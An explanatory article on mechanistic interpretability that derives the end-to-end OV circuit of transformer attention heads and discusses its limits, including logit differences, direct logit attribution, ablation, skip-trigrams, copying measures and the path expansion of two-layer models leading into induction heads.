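# Reading attention heads through their effect on output logits: the end-to-end OV circuit

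## How an attention head reaches the model's prediction

The end-to-end OV circuit of an attention head is a table of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's weights. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Attention heads carry information from earlier places in the text to the place where the model is making its prediction. For each pair of tokens, the table shows how much one token's score as the next token rises or falls when the head draws on the other. "OV" is short for output and value, the two sets of weights that do this part of the head's work.

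The table is a tool from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) derived it for toy models of one and two layers, and researchers have since used it, or close relatives of it, on much larger models. The table is appealing because its rows and columns are labelled with words, so anyone can look up an entry, whereas people can't read a raw weight matrix. But a head is a small part of a model, and later parts may change or cancel its contribution before it reaches the prediction. How far the table can be trusted in a working model therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on how these models turn text into scores.

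### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, had about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Each token has a vector called its embedding, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The embedding matrix W_E holds these vectors as its columns.

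Each position in a transformer has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and only attention layers move information from one position to another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

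Layers only add to the residual stream, so its final state at any position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLP layers. Whatever a head adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

Before the last step, the model normalises this sum by dividing it by a measure of its size, which rescales every component's contribution by the same factor. This factor depends on the whole sum, and researchers usually hold it fixed at the value they observed on the prompt.

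The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per token, and the dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

For a single attention head, the destination here is the position where the model is about to predict the next token. The sources are that position and all earlier ones, because the model does not let a head attend to later positions.

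First, the head's QK circuit computes how much the destination attends to each source. It multiplies the destination's vector by one set of weights to get a query, and each source's vector by another set to get a key. A source's attention score is the dot product of the query with that source's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one.

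Moving the information is a separate operation with separate weights. The head multiplies each source vector x_j by the value matrix W_V, which reduces it to a much shorter vector, typically of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages these short vectors using the attention weights a_j, multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O to bring it back to full length, and adds the result to the destination's residual stream. In symbols, with W_OV standing for the product W_O W_V:

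head output = W_O (a_1 W_V x_1 + a_2 W_V x_2 + …) = a_1 W_OV x_1 + a_2 W_OV x_2 + …

Software usually concatenates the averages from all heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large output matrix, rather than computing each head separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, so the result is exactly the sum of the outputs of independent heads. Without this equivalence, it would make little sense to speak of a single head's effect.

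The right-hand side of the formula is linear in the source vectors as long as the attention weights are fixed. Doubling x_2 doubles its contribution to the output, and if x_2 is the sum of two vectors, the head's response to it is the sum of its responses to each. The weights have to be fixed because they depend on the source vectors through a softmax, which is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues fix them in a thought experiment with two runs. In the first run, they record every head's attention pattern. In the second, they force each head to use its recorded pattern, which makes the logits of an attention-only model (one without MLP layers, and leaving normalisation aside) a linear function of the input tokens. The frozen model omits one effect that changing a token can have, which is to shift the head's attention elsewhere.

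Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) stress in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that two heads with identical attention patterns can carry entirely different information from the same positions. Where a head attends is therefore weak evidence of how it affects the prediction.

### Deriving the table

Suppose a source position holds the token s, and that its residual stream is still nothing more than the embedding of s. The head attends to it with weight a. By the formula above, the head adds a times W_OV times that embedding to the destination. If no later layer interferes, the unembedding turns this vector into a change in every logit at once: a times W_U W_OV times the embedding of s. Doing the same for every token in the vocabulary means replacing the single embedding by the whole matrix W_E, and the result is

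W_U W_OV W_E

The end-to-end OV circuit is a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A source token's contribution to the logits is its column multiplied by its attention weight. When the head attends to several source tokens, their contributions add.

Here, columns correspond to source tokens and rows to output tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the same convention, in which column i holds the logits added at any position that attends to token i, ignoring the scaling from normalisation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write token vectors as rows and multiply in the opposite order (W_E W_OV W_U), so their table has the same numbers but with source tokens as rows. A reader who mixes up the two conventions will take "attending to Paris raises the logit for France" to mean "attending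 to France raises the logit for Paris", which is a different claim for most heads.

The derivation assumes that the source position still holds only the token's embedding. This is reasonable for a head in the first layer, but a later head reads a residual stream to which other layers have already added. For some models, researchers substitute an "effective embedding", the token's vector after the first MLP layer. The derivation also assumes that the head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged.

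Everything the head moves has to pass through the short value vector, so the table, viewed as a matrix, has rank at most the head dimension, which is the length of that vector. For a head dimension of 64, all 50,000 columns are weighted sums of the same 64 lists of logits. The table has 2.5 billion entries, all determined by two thin matrices, W_U W_O and W_V W_E, which together contain 6.4 million numbers. Elhage and colleagues advise keeping the product in this factored form for speed. Because of the low rank, a head cannot store a separate rule for each pair of tokens, and an odd-looking entry may be a by-product of other entries that had more effect on the training loss.

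### A three-token example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream with two coordinates, and it omits normalisation. The embeddings are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The value matrix is the row (1, 0), which keeps the first coordinate of a vector and drops the second. The output matrix is the column (0, 2), which writes twice that number to the second coordinate. The rows of the unembedding are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, −1) for C.

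If the head attends fully to A, the value is 1 and the head writes (0, 2). The dot products of (0, 2) with the three unembedding rows are 0, 2 and −2, and those are the changes in the logits of A, B and C. Repeating the sum for the other two sources fills in the table:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of B | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Logit of C | −2 | 0 | −2 |

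The head dimension is one, so every column must be a multiple of the same list, here (0, +2, −2). The columns for A and C are identical because their embeddings share the same first number, and the column for B is all zeros.

Now suppose the prompt is A B C and the model is predicting the token after C. Without the head, the residual stream at C is C's embedding, (1, 1), and the logits for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0. If the head puts half its attention on A and half on B, it adds half of A's column and half of B's, which is all zeros. The logits therefore change by 0, +1 and −1, to 1, 2 and −1. The odds of B over C rise from e (about 2.7 to 1) to e³ (about 20 to 1), an increase by a factor of e² (about 7.4).

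B's probability rises from 42% to 71%, and C's falls from 16% to 3.5%. A's probability also falls, from 42% to 26%, although its entry in the table is zero.

### Why only differences count

The softmax explains what happened to A. A token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, and A's logit stayed the same while B's rose. But the odds between any two tokens equal e raised to the difference between their logits, regardless of the other tokens. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A head with the column (10, 12, 8) would therefore have exactly the same influence on the model's predictions as one with (0, 2, −2), though the first looks like it promotes every token.

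For this reason, researchers prefer to report logit differences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the text stops before the recipient's name, which should be Mary. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to typical odds of about 35 to 1.

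When analysts want to read single entries rather than differences, they often centre the table by subtracting from each column its average over all output tokens. The simplest way is to subtract the average row from the unembedding before multiplying. According to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation for the TransformerLens research library, centring makes it harder for a component that raises every logit equally to mislead the analyst. The library does this by default, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) includes a short proof that it doesn't change the softmax output. In a centred table, an entry of +2 means that the output token's logit received two units more than the average across output tokens. Centring preserves comparisons within a column but changes comparisons along a row, such as which source token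 raises "France" the most, because it subtracts each column's own average.

### Weights, outputs and interventions

The table comes from the weights alone and covers the whole vocabulary, so it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a prompt for. But a large entry matters only if the head sometimes attends to that token, which depends on the QK circuit.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) starts from a prompt instead. The researcher runs the model, takes the vector that the head added to the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding. DLA therefore uses the attention weights and source vectors from that run, and the source vectors include everything that earlier layers added to them. Like the table, the result can be split by source position. Ferrando and colleagues give the contribution of position j to a token's logit as the attention weight on j times the dot product of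 W_OV x_j with that token's unembedding vector. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these contributions over whole spans of a prompt to compare how much two sources of input influence the next token.

The direct logit attributions (DLA) of all the model's components add up to the entire logit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) checked this on prompts that list example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and then ask for the label of a new sentence. They measured the gap between the right and the wrong label in nats, where one nat is one unit of logit difference. With the normalisation factor held at its observed value, the components' contributions added up to the model's actual gap with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

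The contributions measured by direct logit attribution (DLA) can add up to the correct total and still be assigned to the wrong components. In Qwen3-4B, the average gap on intact prompts was 0.68 nats. Attention layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 nats and layers 21 to 29 only 0.14, while the late MLP layers reduced the gap slightly. Yet the heads that fetch the label from the examples are in layers 21 to 29. Much of what they fetch reaches the logits only after later layers have processed it, and DLA attributes that part to the last component that wrote it.

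The logit lens, a related method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. It gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. According to *U-Space* (2026), the lens assumes that those layers pass the vector on unchanged. This is a poor approximation early in a model, because only the last layers have to store information along the directions the unembedding uses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The OV table relies on the same assumption about the layers between a head's output and the logits, so its entries are more trustworthy for late heads than for early ones.

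Newer lenses try to correct for the missing layers. The tuned lens learns a separate transformation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change in the intermediate vector has on the final vector. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers both.

To find out what difference a head makes, as opposed to what it writes, one has to change its output and let the model run on. Call the head's output a, and let R(a) be everything that later layers go on to add. Both end up in the final sum. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, calls W_U a the direct effect and W_U R(a) the indirect effect. The split is a useful one, but later layers would add a good deal even without this head, so its own influence only appears in a comparison. Swap the output a for some other vector a′ and, with the normalisation factor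 fixed,

original logits − new logits = W_U (a − a′) + W_U (R(a) − R(a′))

The first term is the direct effect, which travels down the residual stream without passing through later layers. The second is the indirect effect, which works by changing what later heads and MLP layers do. DLA is the first term with a′ set to zero.

Ablation measures the two terms together, and the result depends on the choice of a′. Wang and colleagues found that setting a′ to zero gave noisy results, and suggested that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many inputs. This removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they have in common. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those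 would have kept that clue.

Replacing heads' outputs with averages can give very different results depending on which inputs are averaged. Gao and Gao kept 67 selected heads and replaced the output of all the others at the final position with averages over ordinary text. On one kind of label, the gap fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79, barely better than the −0.82 they got by keeping no heads. When they instead averaged over prompts with the same format and label words, a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the gap, and random sets did much worse.

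Researchers often use direct logit attribution (DLA) to form a hypothesis and ablation to test it. In a model that fills a grid with digits, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses DLA to find heads that lower the logits of digits already present in part of the grid, then mean-ablates those heads to see whether the suppression weakens. When the two methods disagree, indirect effects are the first explanation to consider, but later layers may also compensate for the ablated head.

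Path patching separates the two terms. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, run the model on one input and replace a head's output with its output on another input, but only along chosen paths. Isolating the direct effect means using the replacement only in the final sum, while later components still receive the original output. Wang and colleagues also count a path through MLP layers as direct, provided it avoids other heads, whereas the definition above excludes paths through either.

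Gao and Gao ran such an experiment on twenty of the heads that fetch labels in Qwen3-4B. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a second prompt, identical except that one example sentence belonged to the other class. This reduced the gap between the labels by 1.08 nats. The reduction shrank to 0.81 nats when they blocked the change from reaching the attention heads in the last six layers, and to 0.39 when they also blocked it from reaching the MLP layers there. So roughly a third of these heads' effect went straight to the logits, where an OV table would capture it, and later components processed the rest. The direct share was similar in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same blocking did not reduce the effect at all, so its label-fetching heads affect the logits without going through the attention heads or MLPs in the late layers.

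## A one-layer model: reading every entry of the matrix

A model with one attention layer and no MLP layers satisfies both assumptions behind the end-to-end OV circuit. Every source position holds only its token's embedding when the heads read it, and no later layer changes what the heads write. Elhage and colleagues trained such models and read their tables directly. The models typically had 12 heads with a head dimension of 64 and could process up to 2,048 tokens at once.

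Position and normalisation could still have made the matrix's entries misleading. Many transformers add a vector for each token's position to its embedding, so that vector also passes through the value matrix. These models add it only when computing queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but not what it writes. The models normalise the residual stream before the heads and again before the unembedding. Before the heads, the stream at each position is one token's embedding, so the researchers could normalise every embedding in advance and use the results as W_E. Normalising before the unembedding multiplies all the logits at a position by the same factor, which changes the gaps between them but not their order.

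### The logits as a sum of tables

Write t_j for the token at position j, as a list of 50,000 numbers with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Its embedding is then W_E t_j. After the attention layer, the residual stream at position i is the token's own embedding plus the outputs of all the heads, and multiplying this sum by the unembedding gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

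where h runs over the heads, j runs over the positions up to i, and a^h_ij is the weight with which head h attends from i to j.

Elhage and colleagues call W_U W_E the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only represent how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A model with no layers consists of this term alone. In a one-layer model, the heads also account for some of these pairs, and the direct path accounts for the rest.

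Each head also has a QK table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, which lists the attention score for each pair of destination and source tokens. Like an OV table, it has about 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has 12 OV tables, 12 QK tables and the direct path, with more than 62 billion entries computed from about 79 million weights.

### Skip-trigrams

A head's QK and OV tables together describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A trigram is a run of three tokens, and a skip-trigram has a gap after the first. Its three tokens are a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current (destination) token, and the output token whose logit the head changes. To find examples, they picked a source token, then looked up the destination tokens with the largest QK entries for it and the output tokens with the largest entries in its OV column.

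For one head, the source word "perfect" has its largest QK entries with "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a reader's commentary on the study, explains that the OV column for "perfect" raises "perfect" itself the most, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". So if a product review has already used "perfect" and the current word is "looks", this head makes another "perfect" more likely. The QK table limits the repetition to places where an adjective fits, whereas the OV table alone would favour repeating the word anywhere.

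Other skip-trigrams make sense only to someone who knows the kind of text they come from:

| Earlier token | Text now ends in | Output the head raises | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda | dollar sign, backslash | lambda | LaTeX, a typesetting language in which commands start with a backslash |
| nbsp | closing bracket, ampersand | nbsp | HTML code for a space that does not break a line |
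| " Ralph" | R | alph | a name that the tokeniser splits when no space precedes it |
| Israel | K | nes | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The "Ralph" example depends on how tokenisers handle spaces. They usually attach a space to the start of the word that follows, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token. After an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the rarer string "Ralph" becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in completing words split this way. At "R" they attend back to words that start with a space and an R, and they raise the logit of the token that completes the word. The OV table therefore has a large entry for "alph" in the column for " Ralph". This entry is off the diagonal even though the head is in effect copying a name.

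Elhage and colleagues found that most heads use a very large share of their capacity for some form of copying. This is a crude way to use context, because a head in a one-layer model cannot check which token came before the one it copies. Induction heads can make this check, but they need two layers.

Looking up the largest entries has a weakness on the QK side. Because of the softmax, a score matters only relative to the other scores from the same destination. If a destination token's scores are 20 for every source, its attention is spread as evenly as if they were all 0. But ranking destinations for a fixed source compares scores across destinations. The researchers acknowledge the problem and know of no clearly right way to normalise the scores. OV entries do not have this problem, because a source token with a given attention weight changes the logits by the same amounts whichever token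 attends to it.

Token tables also leave out position. A few heads in these models attend mainly to the current token or the one before it, whatever those tokens are. The OV table of such a head is still exact, but it describes pairs of neighbouring tokens, or adds to the direct path, rather than linking distant words.

### Why "keep … in mind" brings "keep … in bay"

The same independence produces predictable mistakes. Let a be the source token, b the destination and c the output. A head's contribution to the logit of c has the form

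f(a, b, c) = f1(a, b) f2(a, c)

where f1 is the attention weight and f2 is the OV entry. No factor depends on b and c together. Suppose that a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and that the OV column for "keep" has +4 for "mind" and +4 for "bay":

| Source "keep", current token | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | +2 | +2 |
| at | +2 | +2 |

The head raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" equally. If we put these phrases in a table with a row for each preposition and a column for each final word, adjusting an attention weight changes a whole row, and adjusting an OV entry changes a whole column. For a fixed source, one head can only produce a table of rank one, but raising only the two correct phrases requires rank two.

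Elhage and colleagues call these side effects bugs, and they found them often. They think the trade-off is probably good on balance, because the head makes two common phrases more likely, and the two wrong phrases it also makes more likely almost never occur. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's predictions. The example still shows a benefit of reading weights, which is that it can predict and explain a specific error that people would be unlikely to test for.

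With more heads the conflict can disappear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe one-layer toy models trained on random tokens with certain skip-trigrams mixed in. These skip-trigrams conflicted in the same way as the "keep" phrases, because several destinations shared a source but needed different outputs. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads.

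The team had not yet worked out how this arrangement computed the right answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives the algorithm for two heads, which can handle a large number of conflicting skip-trigrams without error. Applied to the "keep" phrases, it works as follows:

1. One head always attends from the current token to itself. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay", whether or not "keep" came earlier.
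2. The other head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current token and writes the negative of what its partner wrote.

When "keep" is present, the correct word keeps its boost. When it is absent, the two contributions cancel.

The column for "keep" has no entry for "mind" or "bay" in either head, so someone searching the tables for large entries would never find "keep … in mind", although the model implements it perfectly. They would instead conclude from the largest entries that "in" raises "mind" in one head and lowers it in the other. In practice, the trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head handling a subset of the skip-trigrams.

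### Competition for attention

The cancelling head works because attention weights always sum to one, so when "keep" appears, it draws attention away from the current token. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in every head. Suppose "keep" has an attention score of 3 at some destination and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. Then "keep" receives 67% of the attention. If one more token appears with a score of 5, that share drops to 11%, and the effect of "keep" on the logits shrinks to a sixth of its previous size, even though the OV entries have not changed. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens, but the phrase "skip-trigram" makes this easy to forget.

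A head's OV entries may even depend on which token the head would otherwise have attended to. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer, two-head model that reads two numbers from 1 to 4, in either order, and outputs the token for that pair. Each head learned a strict order of priority. One attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1, and the other has the reverse order.

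When the head that puts 2 first attends to a 3, the other number cannot be a 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. Its column for 3 therefore supports the pairs (3,1), (3,3) and (3,4), but not (3,2). Given a 3 and a 4, the other head attends to the 4 and supports (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4). Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets support from both heads, and the model answers correctly every time. The QK table explains the gap at (3,2), but someone reading only the column for 3 might conclude that the head had failed to learn that pair.

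*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model with a vocabulary of eight tokens, so each head's OV table has 64 entries. Six of the tokens are names. Each sequence presents two names and then repeats one of them, and the model must output the other. With a single head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Its OV table raises the logit of whichever name the head attends to, and the head attended to both about equally. With two heads, each half the size, the model solved all 60 possible sequences. One head raises both names, while the other mainly raises the correct name and lowers the wrong one, so the two heads' effects on the wrong name roughly cancel.

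In Adhikari's averages, this second head attends to the last occurrence of the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once. A one-layer head cannot directly compare names, although this pattern looks like such a comparison. Each position's score depends on its token, its place and the destination, so the ratio between the weights on the first two names is the same whichever of them is repeated. The later occurrence can change those weights only by taking a larger or smaller share of the total. This effect arises in the softmax, and neither table contains an entry for it.

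*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such competition in GPT-2 small, a model that was not built to study it. The researchers split each head's output into features, learned components of which only a few are active at a time, and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. About 100 skip-trigram rules, which link an earlier token to the current one, were enough to describe most features well. But more than a quarter of the features in the first layer also depended on the absence of a third token. One feature is active when "://" came earlier and the current token is "com", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" is also present and draws the attention away. Adding such distracting tokens to the start of real examples weakened the features, and adding more copies weakened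 them further. The distractors occurred naturally in 5 to 25% of the texts that matched a rule, so a list of skip-trigrams is a fair approximation in the first layer but misses a regular part of what heads do.

### Measuring how much a head copies

These tables have too many entries to inspect one by one, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify copying heads. The simplest option is to use the diagonal of the OV table, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. In the one-layer models these entries are mostly positive. Another option is to pick tokens at random and count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or has its own logit among the k it raises most. Using the top k includes cases where a head favours the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. The copy score that later researchers applied to GPT-2 small is related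 to this count.

The researchers settled on a measure that uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and if λ is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. A typical one might give singular words positive weights and plural words negative weights. A positive eigenvalue then means that attending to singular words raises the logits of singular words and lowers those of plural words, while attending to plural words does the reverse.

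A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. Adhikari summarises a matrix's eigenvalues by dividing their sum by the sum of their magnitudes. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a typical random matrix. Elhage and colleagues used their eigenvalue measure to count 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as significantly copying, which agreed with their impression from reading the matrix entries.

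The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a head with positive eigenvalues has a positive diagonal on average. The average can hide exceptions, as this table for a vocabulary of two tokens shows:

| | Source token 1 | Source token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Logit of token 2 | +2 | +4 |

The diagonal sums to 3 and the determinant is (−1)(4) − (−3)(2) = 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the ratio is 1, its maximum. Yet attending to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1 and raises that of token 2, so the head favours token 2 whichever token it attends to. The other measures do better here, because one of the two diagonal entries is negative and only token 2 raises its own logit the most.

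This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 2, point in nearly the same direction. Token 1 is (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1). The matrix leaves (3, −2) unchanged and doubles (1, −1), so the result is (3, −2) minus four times (1, −1), or (−1, 2). Doubling the subtracted part makes the first entry negative. If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowered its own logit, but nothing in a transformer's training forces them to be at right angles.

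The diagonal and the eigenvalues can also change when the model's predictions do not. Adding 10 to every entry of the table leaves the predictions the same, but it raises every diagonal entry by 10 and increases the sum of the eigenvalues. Both measures are easier to interpret on a centred table. Counting how often a token ranks first works with or without centring, because it compares entries within one column. Centring does not fix the two-token example, though. The columns become (−1.5, 1.5) and (−3.5, 3.5), with eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the ratio is still 1.

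Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases. They treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, since a matrix is unlikely to have them by chance, but not as proof. They also doubt that copying has one correct definition. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head copies these features but may not raise the logit of the exact token it attends to, so counting the tokens that raise their own logits could miss it.

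Later evidence also suggests that copying is a matter of degree. A single skip-trigram needs only one dimension of a head's value vector, while copying arbitrary words needs many. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features of attention layers in an 18-layer model by the heads that carry them. They therefore expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but the cluster sizes formed a continuum. A statement like "10 of 12 heads copy" thus depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

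### Getting the eigenvalues from a small matrix

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix directly is very slow, and storing the matrix takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Because the OV table has low rank, its nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from a much smaller matrix. The table is the product AB, where A = W_U W_O is 50,000 by 64 and B = W_V W_E is 64 by 50,000. The smaller matrix is BA, which is only 64 by 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as AB.

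To prove this, suppose ABv = λv and λ is not zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv). The vector Bv cannot be zero, because then ABv would be zero too, so Bv is an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. The argument also works with A and B swapped. The table's remaining eigenvalues, at least 49,936 of them, are zero and do not affect the ratio.

We can check this with the three-token example from the previous section, where A is the column (0, 2, −2) and B is the row (1, 0, 1). BA is the single number 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, which equals the sum of the full table's diagonal entries, 0, 0 and −2.

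For a real head, forming BA from A and B takes about 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Computing the diagonal of AB takes even less work, since each entry is the dot product of one row of A with one column of B. To estimate how often a token raises its own logit most, a researcher can compute one column at a time for a random sample of tokens, without storing the whole table. Elhage and colleagues write that the right algorithm can make a computation that is painfully slow on a GPU instant on a CPU.

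The shortcut does not work for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures a matrix's overall size. In the three-token example, the norm is 4 for the full table but 2 for BA. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly used the shortcut for this norm in their software when they measured how strongly heads in a two-layer model feed into one another. They later published a corrected diagram that showed more interaction between heads. The squared norm of AB can instead be computed as the sum of the diagonal of (A^T A)(B B^T), which also involves only 64-by-64 matrices. In the example, this gives 8 × 2 = 16, the square of 4.

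### A complete table and an explanation

Even an exact entry needs careful interpretation when it is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues compare the tables to the weights of a regression with correlated variables, where several variables can explain the same effect and the fitting procedure may give the weight to any of them. Similarly, a head may have a zero entry for a pair of tokens because another head attends to the same source and already supplies the effect. A zero in one head's table therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned the pattern.

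Jermyn and colleagues report moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads in their 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. If attention features are spread across heads, one head's table often shows only part of a feature.

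The tables are also too large to read in full. At one entry per second, reading a single head's OV table would take about 80 years. Elhage and colleagues claim to understand one-layer models only in the way someone understands a giant linear regression, or a large database they know how to query. They can look up any entry and say what it does, and they see no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but there is, in their words, "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They hoped some matrix decomposition would give a shorter description, but had not found one they considered clearly right.

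## A two-layer model: paths that run through later heads and neurons

In a one-layer model, a head's OV table and attention weights together give its whole effect on the logits. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head's table is still exact for the direct path from its output to the unembedding. But the second-layer heads also compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that includes this output, and the table leaves out the resulting effects on the logits.

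### Expanding the logits into paths

Elhage and colleagues write a two-layer attention-only model as a product with one factor per layer and then multiply it out. This turns the logits into a sum over every path from an input token to the output. Let A^h be the attention pattern of head h, arranged as a matrix with a row for each destination position and a column for each source position. Leaving normalisation aside, the sum has three kinds of term:

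| Path | Movement between positions | Effect of a token on the logits | Number of terms with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | none | W_U W_E | 1 |
| One head from either layer | A^h | W_U W^h_OV W_E | 24 |
| A first-layer head, then a second-layer head | A^h2 A^h1 | W_U W^h2_OV W^h1_OV W_E | 144 |

The first two kinds also occur in a one-layer model. The single-head terms are the end-to-end OV circuits. For a second-layer head, this term covers only what the head reads from the source token's original embedding.

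The third kind of path is a chain, in which a first-layer head carries information from position k to position j and a second-layer head carries it on to i. If the second head at i gives j a weight of 0.6, and the first head at j gives k a weight of 0.5, the route has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The matrix product A^h2 A^h1 sums the weights of these routes over every intermediate position. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix. It comes from V-composition, in which a later head reads an earlier head's output through its own value weights.

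Virtual heads can move information from positions that single heads rarely attend to. Two previous-token heads in a row fetch information from two tokens back, and Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, but 9,504 virtual heads made from chains of two and 380,160 made from chains of three. An ordinary head has more capacity than a small task needs, such as checking whether a text is in the first or third person, so a model might use virtual heads for such tasks.

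A first-layer head can also influence the second layer's queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition). Neither adds a separate term to the sum, because both change the second-layer pattern A^h2, which is held fixed in the expansion.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The name consists of three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley", so the model has to predict "ley". An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, "urs", and raises the logit of the token it attends to, "ley". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

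A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow "urs", while an induction head can use the token that followed "urs" earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where such statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

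The mechanism needs two heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley", it adds a transformed copy of the embedding of "urs" to the residual stream.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token. At the second "urs", the query therefore matches the key at the first "ley".
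3. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit copies "ley" to the output.

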